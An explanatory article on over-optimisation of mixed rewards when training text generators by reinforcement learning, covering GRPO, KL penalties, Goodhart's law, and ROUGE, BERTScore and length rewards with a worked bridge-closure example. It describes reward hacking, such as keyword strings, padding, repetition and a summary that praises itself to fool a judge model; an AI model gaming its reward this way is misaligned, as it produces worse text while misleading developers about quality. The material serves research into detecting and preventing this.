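# Over-optimisation of mixed rewards in reinforcement learning for text generation

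## Training a text generator on several automatic scores

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of automatic scores, the sum can keep rising after the text has started to get worse. This failure is called over-optimisation of mixed rewards. It happens because no formula measures the quality of a summary, a translation or an answer. Developers instead use computable substitutes, such as the number of words a summary shares with one that a person wrote, and text can score well on these substitutes without being good.

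### The training loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each output y that could follow a prompt x. The training program draws a prompt from a data set, samples one or more outputs from the policy, and computes a number called the *reward* for each output. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

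According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), reinforcement learning for text generation differs from its older use in games and control problems in that the output does not determine the next prompt, and one reward usually covers the whole output, however long it is. A useless sentence at the end of a good summary is therefore rewarded along with the good part.

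A small invented case shows the loop at work. Suppose the policy has to summarise this news item:

> The Harwick council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for five months from 1 June. Engineers found cracks in two of its supports during a March inspection. Buses will use the Station Road crossing until the bridge reopens.

The data set also holds a 20-word *reference summary* written by an editor, which the policy does not see: "The Harwick council voted to close the Mill Street bridge for five months after engineers found cracks in its supports." Here are four outputs the policy might produce.

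| Output | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Cracked supports will shut the Mill Street bridge in Harwick for about five months, councillors have decided. | 17 |
| Keyword string | Harwick council voted close Mill Street bridge five months engineers found cracks supports | 13 |
| Padded summary | The Harwick council voted to close the Mill Street bridge for five months. The closure will last for five months, and the bridge will be closed during that time. This is an important decision for Harwick, and many people who use the bridge will be affected by the decision to close it. | 52 |
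| Self-praising summary | This summary is accurate, neutral and complete. The Harwick council voted to close the Mill Street bridge for good. | 19 |

Most readers would pick the paraphrase. The keyword string has the right words but no grammar. The padded summary repeats the same point three times and leaves out the cracks, and the self-praising summary gives the wrong length for the closure.

### The mixed reward and the update

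The reward for this summariser has four *components*. ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that an output shares with the reference. BERTScore matches the words of the two texts by the similarity of their vector representations, so that a synonym can earn credit. A length score depends only on how long the output is. The last component, the *principle reward*, comes from a separately trained model that judges whether an output follows stated principles, for instance that a summary should be accurate and neutral. The *mixed reward* is their weighted sum, written here for any number K of components:

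R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + w_K·r_K

Each r is the score of one component, and each w is a weight that the designer chooses. The update uses only the total R, so a gain on one component can offset a loss on another.

How strongly an output gets reinforced depends on its *advantage*, meaning how much better it scored than some comparison level. Older methods often trained a second network to estimate that level. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of n outputs to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

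Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)

Suppose the four Harwick summaries form one group, and their mixed rewards are 0.50 for the paraphrase, 0.60 for the keyword string, 0.40 for the padded summary and 0.70 for the self-praising one. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation about 0.11, which gives advantages of roughly −0.45, +0.45, −1.34 and +1.34. The update makes the self-praising summary more probable and the paraphrase less probable. The paraphrase becomes less probable because its reward is below the group mean, even if that reward isn't bad in itself.

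Lambert points out that when all the outputs for a prompt score nearly alike, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences between them. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, but they then lose some of the signal from hard prompts on which only one or two outputs succeed.

Many such updates can carry the policy a long way from the fluent model it started as. Most developers therefore add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the starting model π₀. The training program then maximises

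E[R] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

and both averages run over outputs that the current policy π produces. The quantity KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models have identical probabilities. The constant β sets the price. Some implementations subtract the charge from the reward, while standard GRPO puts it directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

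The KL penalty is largest when the policy often produces text that the starting model would almost never produce. It therefore works reasonably well against the keyword string, which a fluent model is unlikely to write. It works less well against the padded summary, which is dull but ordinary English that the starting model might also write.

### Why designers combine scores

Few projects can pay people to supply the reward, because the policy changes with every update and each round of training needs judgements of fresh outputs. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, give this as the reason for using automated metrics, which are cheap and, in newer versions, agree better with human judgement than older ones did.

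Text generators are trained on automatic scores because these are cheaper than human ratings, and on several at once because each score misses errors that another can catch. In an early medical example, *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) trained a model to condense the findings of chest X-ray reports into a short summary. Earlier work had found factual errors in about 30% of the summaries from such a model. Training on ROUGE, which measures word overlap, did not guarantee that these errors would be avoided, because "pneumonia is seen" and "pneumonia is not seen" share nearly all their words. In one of the paper's examples, a summary that wrongly denied a collapsed lung scored 0.77 on ROUGE-L, a variant based on the longest sequence of words in common, while a correct summary of the same report scored 0.44.

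To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues added a second component to the reward. A rule-based program identified the conditions reported as present in the generated summary and in the radiologist's own, and returned the fraction on which the two agreed. The reward was the weighted sum r = λ₁·r_ROUGE + λ₂·r_facts, with both scores between 0 and 1. They also tried BERTScore, but found that it carried over poorly from web and news text to radiology. They trained one model on each reward alone and one on both, and compared them with the model before reinforcement learning. Factual F1 is an accuracy measure that a model cannot raise simply by never reporting rare diseases. The results on reports from Stanford's hospital were as follows:

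| Reward in training | ROUGE-L | Factual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.6 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE only | 49.5 | 63.2 |
| Factual accuracy only | 48.0 | 65.9 |
| Both | 49.3 | 64.5 |

The summed reward kept almost all of the ROUGE gain and most of the factual gain. More surprisingly, training on word overlap alone raised factual F1 by 7.3 points (second row), even though that reward doesn't check facts. A crude proxy can therefore improve a model somewhat.

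Two radiologists then ranked summaries of 50 reports without knowing where each came from. On factual correctness, they preferred the model trained with both rewards in 31% of comparisons and the starting model in 14%. The figures for overall quality were 48% and 28%, but for fluency they were 7% and 33%. Neither reward measured fluency. Zhang and colleagues had kept a third term in the loss, the ordinary objective of predicting the reference text, partly to protect fluency, but it did not fully do so. They also stopped each run at its best validation score, so the experiment shows the effects of a mixed reward under moderate optimisation, but not those of longer training.

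In 2022, Ramamurthy and colleagues released RL4LMs, an open-source toolkit with 16 metrics that developers could use as rewards or for evaluation. The metrics included ROUGE and other word-overlap scores, BERTScore and other semantic scores, measures of diversity and fluency, and classifiers trained on human preferences. The researchers warned that it is easy to find nonsense that scores well on imperfect metrics that use neural networks. In a test on film reviews, the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive the text sounded. Without a KL penalty, policies easily reached high rewards, but their text became less natural, as measured by an ordinary language model. The researchers also evaluated models on each task in their benchmark with a mix of metrics, so that a model could not rank highest by exploiting a single one.

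According to Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, the first text metrics that researchers used as rewards measured word overlap, and models trained on them produced disfluent text that scored highly. To counter this, researchers mixed in the ordinary training loss or wrote additional rewards by hand. They later moved to semantic metrics, which reduced the problem. Gehrmann argues that a diverse set of reward signals can still reduce the problems of optimising a single objective.

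Mixed rewards are still commonly used. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses a weighted sum of a topic score and a length score as the reward in GRPO. *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a summariser for the memory of AI agents, combines a judge model's scores for precision and recall with a length penalty. The reward in the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) has thirty-four weighted components, some of which are scores and others penalties.

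### Goodhart's law and the rise-then-fall curve

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, about monetary policy, that a regularity in the statistics tends to break down once policymakers try to use it as a means of control. Most people now quote *Goodhart's law* in a later paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When people write summaries in good faith, the ones that share more words with an editor's version probably tend to be better. Training on ROUGE puts pressure on that regularity because it rewards any text that shares those words, good or bad.

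A *proxy reward* is a score that stands in for quality during training. To tell whether the text is improving, developers need a *held-out measure*, which is a judgement by people or by a scorer not used in training. *Over-optimisation* is continued training that raises the proxy reward while the held-out measure falls. *Reward hacking* is the narrower term for gaining reward through a flaw in the score, as the self-praising summary does if the principle model treats its first sentence as true. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may also earn high rewards on new prompts, because the problem is in what the reward measures.

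Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the effect its first careful measurement. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, play the part of the people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, kept a tenth of the pairs for validation, and trained smaller proxy models on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and followed its gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

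R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here d is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point. The constant α governs the early gain, and the fitted constant β, which is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty, governs how quickly that gain shrinks. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the slope is zero. At about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL, the score has fallen back to its starting value. The formula is unreliable very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

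Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to optimisation moving the policy towards text unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where the link between proxy and quality weakens. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which fits this account if they are more robust on unfamiliar text. Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing outputs by proxy score still raises quality on average, by the gain in proxy score multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

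Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not over-optimise more. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they cautioned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

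*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. They proved that with M comparisons the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, KL), and this law closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. Moving the policy further than the data support adds risk without improving the result.

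All of these curves describe a single target that a model learned from preferences, whereas a mixed reward can combine different kinds of components. More preference data might improve the principle reward in the Harwick example, but it would not change ROUGE, which is a fixed formula. Each of the four components can also have its own turning point.

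## ROUGE and BERTScore as rewards

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) and BERTScore both score an output by comparing it with a reference text. Lin (2004) proposed ROUGE, the older of the two, as a low-effort way to evaluate summarisation programs against human-written summaries.

### How ROUGE counts words

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L takes the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words stand in between. Each variant yields three numbers:

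precision P = matches / units in the output

recall R = matches / units in the reference

F = 2·P·R / (P + R)

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L match single words, and ROUGE-2 matches word pairs. A word counts as a match at most as often as it occurs in the reference. If "bridge" occurs once in the reference, an output that contains it five times still gets only one match for it.

The reference summary for the Harwick story has 20 words: "The Harwick council voted to close the Mill Street bridge for five months after engineers found cracks in its supports." It contains all 13 words of the keyword string, so precision is 13/13 = 1, recall is 13/20 = 0.65, and F is 1.30/1.65 = 0.79.

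The paraphrase was "Cracked supports will shut the Mill Street bridge in Harwick for about five months, councillors have decided." Ten of its 17 words match: "supports", "the", "Mill", "Street", "bridge", "in", "Harwick", "for", "five" and "months". Precision is 10/17 = 0.59, recall is 10/20 = 0.50, and F is 0.54. The paraphrase gets no credit for "shut", "councillors" and "decided", although they mean the same as the editor's words. Some implementations first reduce words to their stems, so that "cracked" matches "cracks". That would raise F to 0.59, still far below the keyword string's score.

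The F-scores of all four outputs are:

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword string | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Self-praising summary (wrong duration) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrase | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Padded summary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

ROUGE-2 penalises the keyword string more, because dropping the small words breaks up many word pairs. It penalises the paraphrase even more, and the paraphrase comes last. On all three variants, the summary that says the bridge will close "for good" scores higher than the accurate paraphrase.

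As with the pneumonia sentences, a small change that reverses the meaning hardly lowers ROUGE. If the policy copied the reference but wrote "nine months" for "five months", ROUGE-1 would be 0.95. If it instead wrote that the council "voted not to close" the bridge, ROUGE-1 would be 0.98.

### How BERTScore matches words

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to give credit for synonyms. They note that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", word-overlap metrics such as BLEU (a precision-based relative of ROUGE) score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

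BERTScore starts by running both texts through a pretrained language model such as BERT, which turns each token into a vector. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". The program then computes the cosine similarity of every reference token with every output token, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Next comes greedy matching: each token takes its most similar partner in the other text, and several tokens may take the same partner. With x for the reference tokens, y for the output tokens and all vectors scaled to length 1, the scores are

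R = average over reference tokens xᵢ of maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

P = average over output tokens yⱼ of maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

and F combines them as in ROUGE. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues also offer an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more.

In this example with invented similarities, the reference fragment is "close for five months" and the output fragment is "shut for about five months".

| Reference ↓ / Output → | shut | for | about | five | months |
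|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close | **0.90** | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| for | 0.78 | **0.98** | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| five | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.86 | **0.98** | 0.85 |
| months | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 | **0.98** |

The largest values in the rows are 0.90, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.98, so recall, their average, is 0.96. The largest values in the columns are 0.90, 0.98, 0.86, 0.98 and 0.98, so precision is 0.94, and F is 0.95. BERTScore gives "shut" almost full credit for matching "close", while ROUGE would give it none.

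Now suppose the output contains "nine", and "nine" has a similarity of 0.95 with "five". Recall falls to 0.953, precision to 0.934 and F to 0.943, so the wrong number lowers F by less than 0.01. BERT was trained largely to predict missing words, and "five" and "nine" fit the same gaps, so their vectors are close even though they state different facts. The effect is smaller in a whole sentence. If the policy copied the 20-word reference with that one error, and the neighbouring vectors stayed the same, the score would be about 0.998. Adding "not" before "to close" in an otherwise exact copy would give about 0.996, if the best match for "not" had a similarity of 0.85. Dropping a "not" that the reference contains would lower the score by the same amount, because swapping the two texts doesn't change F.

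Greedy matching also helps explain why raw scores lie in a narrow band. Each token is scored by its similarity to the closest token in the other text, even when none is close. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues suggest that the geometry of the vectors also contributes. On PyPI's *BERTScore* page, the developers acknowledge that the range is "exceedingly small" with RoBERTa, the model they recommend for English, and that good and bad examples get very similar scores.

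Their remedy is to report (F − b)/(1 − b), where the baseline b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. The example output in CERN's *bert-score 0.3.13*, a copy of the package's documentation, shows a raw F of 0.959 rescaled to 0.759. That implies a b of about 0.83, so two unrelated English sentences typically score about 0.83, and nearly all the useful variation lies between there and 1. Rescaling widens this range without changing the order of any two outputs. Under GRPO, rescaling makes no difference when BERTScore is the only reward, because the advantages are the same, but the narrow range matters once other rewards are added.

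BERTScore's vectors carry some information about word order. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues tested this with sentence pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how reliably each metric scored true paraphrases above pairs like this one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. ROUGE-L scored 0.740 on ordinary question pairs and 0.536 on scrambled ones, while BERTScore scored 0.761 and 0.685. A classifier trained on scrambled pairs reached 0.831. BERTScore handles scrambled pairs clearly better than ROUGE-L, but it still often gives a high score to a sentence with a different meaning.

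### What summarisers learned from each score

Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, ran the most direct early comparison. They first trained a small network to imitate reference summaries, then continued with reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L, on BERTScore, or on both with equal weights. Some versions kept the imitation objective as a further term in the loss. The results on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with summaries of several sentences, were:

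| Training after the imitation stage | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Repeated five-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8 | 29.5 | not reported |
| ROUGE-L | 60.1 | 33.9 | not reported |
| ROUGE-L and imitation | 61.4 | 33.1 | 66.8% |
| ROUGE-L and BERTScore | 65.0 | 33.6 | 50.4% |
| BERTScore and imitation | 66.6 | 31.3 | 26.0% |
| BERTScore | 66.9 | 31.0 | 22.0% |

On this data set, training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-L by 4.4 points but lowered BERTScore by 2.7, so BERTScore detected damage that ROUGE-L missed. Training on BERTScore alone raised both scores, with no sign of harm in ROUGE-L.

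The damage seems to have been repetition. When the reward was ROUGE-L, two thirds of the five-word sequences were repeats, even with the imitation term to keep the model stable. One reason may be that repeating a phrase lowers precision somewhat but never lowers recall, and can raise the ROUGE-L score overall. In the Harwick paraphrase, "supports" comes too early to match the editor's word order. Adding a second "supports" at the end, after "decided", raises ROUGE-L from 0.38 to 0.42.

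Adding the two scores kept nearly all of the ROUGE-L gain and about half of the BERTScore gain, but left more than twice as much repetition as BERTScore alone. On Gigaword, a set of one-sentence news summaries, 18.4% of single words were repeats with the summed reward, compared with 11.6% for ROUGE-L with imitation and 7.2% for BERTScore alone.

Crowd workers compared summaries of 500 articles from the BERTScore-only model and the model trained on ROUGE-L and imitation. On CNN/Daily Mail, they rated the BERTScore-only summaries more fluent in 54.0% of cases and less fluent in 31.7%. They rated them more relevant in 48.7% of cases and less relevant in 38.5%. The Gigaword results also favoured the BERTScore-only model. Li, Lei and colleagues did not ask crowd workers to assess the model trained on both scores, so the only evidence on the mixture comes from automatic measures.

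Other researchers still used ROUGE as the reward and relied on the imitation term to keep the text coherent. Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021), in *RewardsOfSum*, did so with PEGASUS, a large pretrained summariser, on nine data sets. One of their methods learned only from sampled summaries that scored higher than the model's own most likely summary, and another compared two or three candidates. With all the training data, the best method for each data set raised ROUGE-L on eight of the nine, by up to 1.5 points. Since ROUGE-L was also the reward, these gains show that the optimisation worked but are weak evidence that the summaries got better. Parnell and colleagues recommend choosing a reward that matches the evaluation metric. That is sensible for winning a benchmark, but it removes the held-out measure that could reveal over-optimisation.

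### The PrefBERT comparison

The networks of 2019 were small and not very fluent to begin with. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with modern chat models and GRPO in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, separately on each of four rewards. The first two were ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The third was their own PrefBERT, a small model with 150 million parameters that predicts a quality rating from the reference and the output together. They trained it on about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5. The fourth was a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, which scores an answer without a reference.

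The prompts came from three collections of open-ended questions and instructions, including ELI5, in which Reddit users explain things in simple terms. Training made one pass through about 29,500 prompts. GPT-4 then rated the answers to about 3,300 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. Four members of the team also rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing which model had written each answer.

| Reward | GPT-4 rating, 1.5B model | GPT-4 rating, 3B model | Human rating, 3B model | Repeated word pairs, 3B model |
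|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 4.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 8.6% |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 4.6% |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 4.3% |
| General reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 4.2% |

GPT-4 rated both models' answers lower after training on either metric. The smaller model declined most, with the share of its answers rated 4 or 5 falling from 39% to 9% with ROUGE-L and to 7% with BERTScore. Training on ROUGE-L again caused repetition, though far less than in 2019. Models trained on either metric also tended to give generic answers. When asked to categorise three AI technologies, they often just defined each one.

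The human raters judged ROUGE and BERTScore more favourably, rating the 3B models trained with them slightly above the starting model. They gave a 4 or 5 to about 41% of these models' answers, compared with 38% for the starting model and 51% for the model trained with PrefBERT. They strongly disliked the answers from the model trained with the general reward model, which averaged 710 words.

The human ratings need some caution, partly because the raters were members of the team. PrefBERT's printed overall mean of 3.36 also cannot be right, since it is lower than its mean on each of the three collections (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). The evidence of damage to the 1.5B models comes from GPT-4 alone, but a drop from 39% to single figures is probably too large to be a quirk of the judge.

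The rewards rose surprisingly little over the whole run, ROUGE-L by 0.05 and BERTScore by 0.25, so these policies did not learn to exploit either metric dramatically. Li, Chang and colleagues think the signal was too weak. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft of the study by Liang, Li and colleagues, shows how weak it can be. One prompt asked for a 66-word appeal to save a television series. One answer ran to 688 words and disputed the request, and a person rated it 1 out of 5. Another made the appeal in 58 words and was rated 4. The long answer scored 0.06 on ROUGE-L and the short one 0.08, while BERTScore put the long answer ahead, 0.82 to 0.80. Lambert's warning about GRPO's division by the standard deviation applies when scores are this close.

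### A test of BERTScore alone in 2026

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (September 2026) tested BERTScore on a different task. They trained a model to reconstruct a short text from the internal state of another language model that had just read it. Because the original text was known, they could measure what the reconstruction lost. Using only the reconstruction, a second model answered one question about the gist and one about a detail, and a judge model checked the answers against the original.

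The team sampled eight reconstructions of each training text and used a reward to pick a better and a worse one. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred text more probable and the rejected text less so. The only difference of interest between the runs was the reward that picked the pairs. Results on 1,560 held-out texts were:

| Reward that picked the pairs | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
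|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| Gist score | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail score | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |

Preference training on BERTScore lowered both content scores, but by less than 0.01, which could easily be chance. It also did not raise BERTScore itself, so the result is poor evidence of over-optimisation and instead suggests that the model could learn little from BERTScore.

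The other two runs are more informative. Training on the detail score also improved the gist score, which was not part of that reward, but BERTScore fell from 0.424 to 0.364. A developer who tracked only BERTScore would have wrongly judged this model to be worse.

### When word overlap is good enough

The strongest recent case for overlap rewards comes from Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*. They used BLEU, which combines the precision of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences:

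BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the precision for sequences of n words and wₙ is its weight. BP is a brevity penalty, equal to 1 when the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference length and c is the output length. Without BP, a policy could score well by producing only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference.

Chang and colleagues first checked how often BLEU agrees with people. They took about 900 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had voted, and had strong language models write reference answers. With five references, BLEU scored the users' favourite higher in 74.2% of pairs, compared with about 77% for two leading reward models and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU with one reference.

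Agreement depended heavily on the references. It was above 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 60.9% with one from a model of half a billion parameters, which was worse than choosing answers by length. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 69.5%, probably because they were about 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared. BLEU also did badly on mathematics and reasoning, where a correct answer can take many forms.

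The team then used BLEU as the only reward in GRPO. They chose the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model had scored lowest and made one pass through them. The table shows average scores across four instruction-following benchmarks, as judged by a language model. The last column shows the results of supervised fine-tuning on the same references for the same number of steps.

| Starting model | Before | BLEU reward | Reward model | Imitation |
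|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |

BLEU came close to the reward model on two of the three models. Random rewards did almost nothing for the 7B model and harmed the 3B one, so the gains come from BLEU. Two members of the team compared 120 pairs of answers blind and judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. In an automatic fact-checking test, the BLEU-trained model scored higher than the one trained with the reward model on two sets of questions and level with it on a third.

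The imitation column makes these results less impressive, since training directly on the references did as well as BLEU on one model and better on the other two. A BLEU reward may be little more than an indirect way to imitate good references, in which case the quality of those references limits how well the model can do.

That would also explain why Chang and colleagues saw large gains while Li, Chang and colleagues saw losses. Chang and colleagues began with models that had little or no training as assistants, and about half of their references came from people and half from language models such as ChatGPT. Li, Chang and colleagues began with finished chat models, and some of their references were casual Reddit posts, which they suspect were poor or wrong. When they trained the 3B model to imitate their references, its GPT-4 rating fell from 3.59 to 2.59, so a reward for resembling those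 references was unlikely to help.

Further runs by Chang and colleagues were consistent with this. Training with BLEU as the reward on the thousand hardest prompts raised the 7B model's average score from 34.3 to 45.3. On a thousand easy prompts, where the model's answers already resembled the references, the average fell to 33.4. With the overlong Gemini references, it rose only from 34.3 to 34.6. BERTScore as the reward, with five references per prompt, reached 44.2, the same as BLEU with five references.

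So overlap seems to be enough when the references are clearly better than what the policy writes, are of similar length, and leave little room for a different good answer. All these runs were short, so they do not show what would happen if training continued after the policy had caught up with its references.

### Whether the two scores check each other

Designers usually add BERTScore to ROUGE in the hope that each metric will make up for the other's weaknesses. This hope is partly justified for repetition and broken grammar, since training on ROUGE-L alone lowered BERTScore in 2019. BERTScore should also restore much of the credit that the Harwick paraphrase loses under ROUGE for using synonyms.

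The two scores still share their most serious weakness, which is that they compare a summary only with the reference and not with the news item. Suppose a summary adds that buses will use the Station Road crossing. This is true and useful, but the editor left it out of the reference, so the sentence lowers both scores, much as it would if the policy had invented it. But a summary with one wrong number scores almost perfectly on both.

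In an example from Li, Lei and colleagues, ROUGE-L and BERTScore were both higher for a garbled headline than for a good one. The reference headline was "european finance ministers urge swedes to vote yes to euro". One model's version ended with "vote yes to adopting euro", which is fine, and another's ended with "vote yes to euro euro". The good version scored 88.9 on ROUGE-L and 90.4 on BERTScore, while the garbled one scored 93.5 and 95.1, so adding the two scores could not have corrected the mistake.

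Using more references helps, but not always. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed more with people as the number of references rose from one to five. In training, their five-reference reward did better than rewards based on a single reference from any one language model, but slightly worse than the reward based on the mixed human and machine references.

A more targeted remedy is to score names and numbers separately. Zhao and colleagues compute an F-score on only the proper nouns and numbers in the two texts. For a copy of the Harwick reference with "nine" in place of "five", three of the four such words match ("Harwick", "Mill" and "Street"), so the score is 0.75, compared with 0.95 for ROUGE-1. Adding a "not" would leave the score unchanged. When they gave this measure a weight of 0.3 beside the gist and detail scores, the match of names and numbers improved from 0.211 to 0.228,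 and each of the other two scores fell by about 0.01.

Chang and colleagues also tried combining scores, and their results suggest that it helps to combine an overlap metric with a score that does not depend on the same reference. BLEU combined with ROUGE-L matched human judgements about as often as BLEU alone. The average of BLEU and a reward model that uses no reference matched them more often than either did separately. As a training reward, however, that average did not improve on BLEU alone. The 7B model scored 43.9 with the average and 45.3 with BLEU.

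## The length reward

Unlike ROUGE and BERTScore, a length score can be computed without a reference text, because it only counts words, tokens or characters. Designers include it when they want text of a certain length, such as a summary that fits on a phone screen. They also use it to stop the model from writing longer text just to raise its other scores, since several of them tend to rise with length.

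### Four forms

The simplest form is a bonus for every word. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, used

bonus = words in the output / 100

A penalty beyond a limit leaves the text alone until it reaches a set length. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026), which searches for good prompts and does not retrain the model, pairs ROUGE with a brevity score of this kind. For an output of n tokens and two limits a < b, the score is

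brevity = 1 if n ≤ a, (b − n)/(b − a) if a < n < b, and 0 if n ≥ b

A band around the reference length penalises text that is too short as well as text that is too long. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to write the next message that a particular person would write, and compared its length with that of the person's real message. If q is the output length divided by the reference length, the penalty is

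p = min(λ_short · max((q_min − q)/q_min, 0) + λ_long · max((q − q_max)/q_max, 0), p_cap)

For Reddit comments, the band ran from 0.8 to 1.1 times the real length. The weights were 0.45 for short text and 0.15 for long text, and the penalty could not exceed 0.25.

The last form is a yes-or-no test, which gives 1 if the output is within a limit and 0 otherwise. *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (2025) uses such a test for evaluation and reports the share of summaries that exceed a character limit. As a reward, the test gives a policy no credit for getting closer to the limit, and its jumps from 0 to 1 can outweigh smoother scores in a sum.

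The table shows all four forms applied to the Harwick summaries. The brevity score starts to fall at 30 words and reaches 0 at 60. The band uses the Reddit settings with the 20-word reference, and the test has a limit of 30 words.

| Output | Words | Bonus | Brevity score | Band penalty | Yes-or-no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 17 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Keyword string | 13 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1 |
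| Padded summary | 52 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Self-praising summary | 19 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

The padded summary gets a lower score under three of the four forms of the length reward, but it ranks first under the bonus. None of the four forms gives the accurate paraphrase a higher score than the self-praising summary, which gets the length of the closure wrong.

### A proxy and a brake

A policy can exploit a length bonus by padding and a length limit by stopping mid-sentence. The first 30 words of the padded summary end with "during that time. This", yet they would earn full marks on both the brevity score and the yes-or-no test, because a word count does not detect an unfinished sentence.

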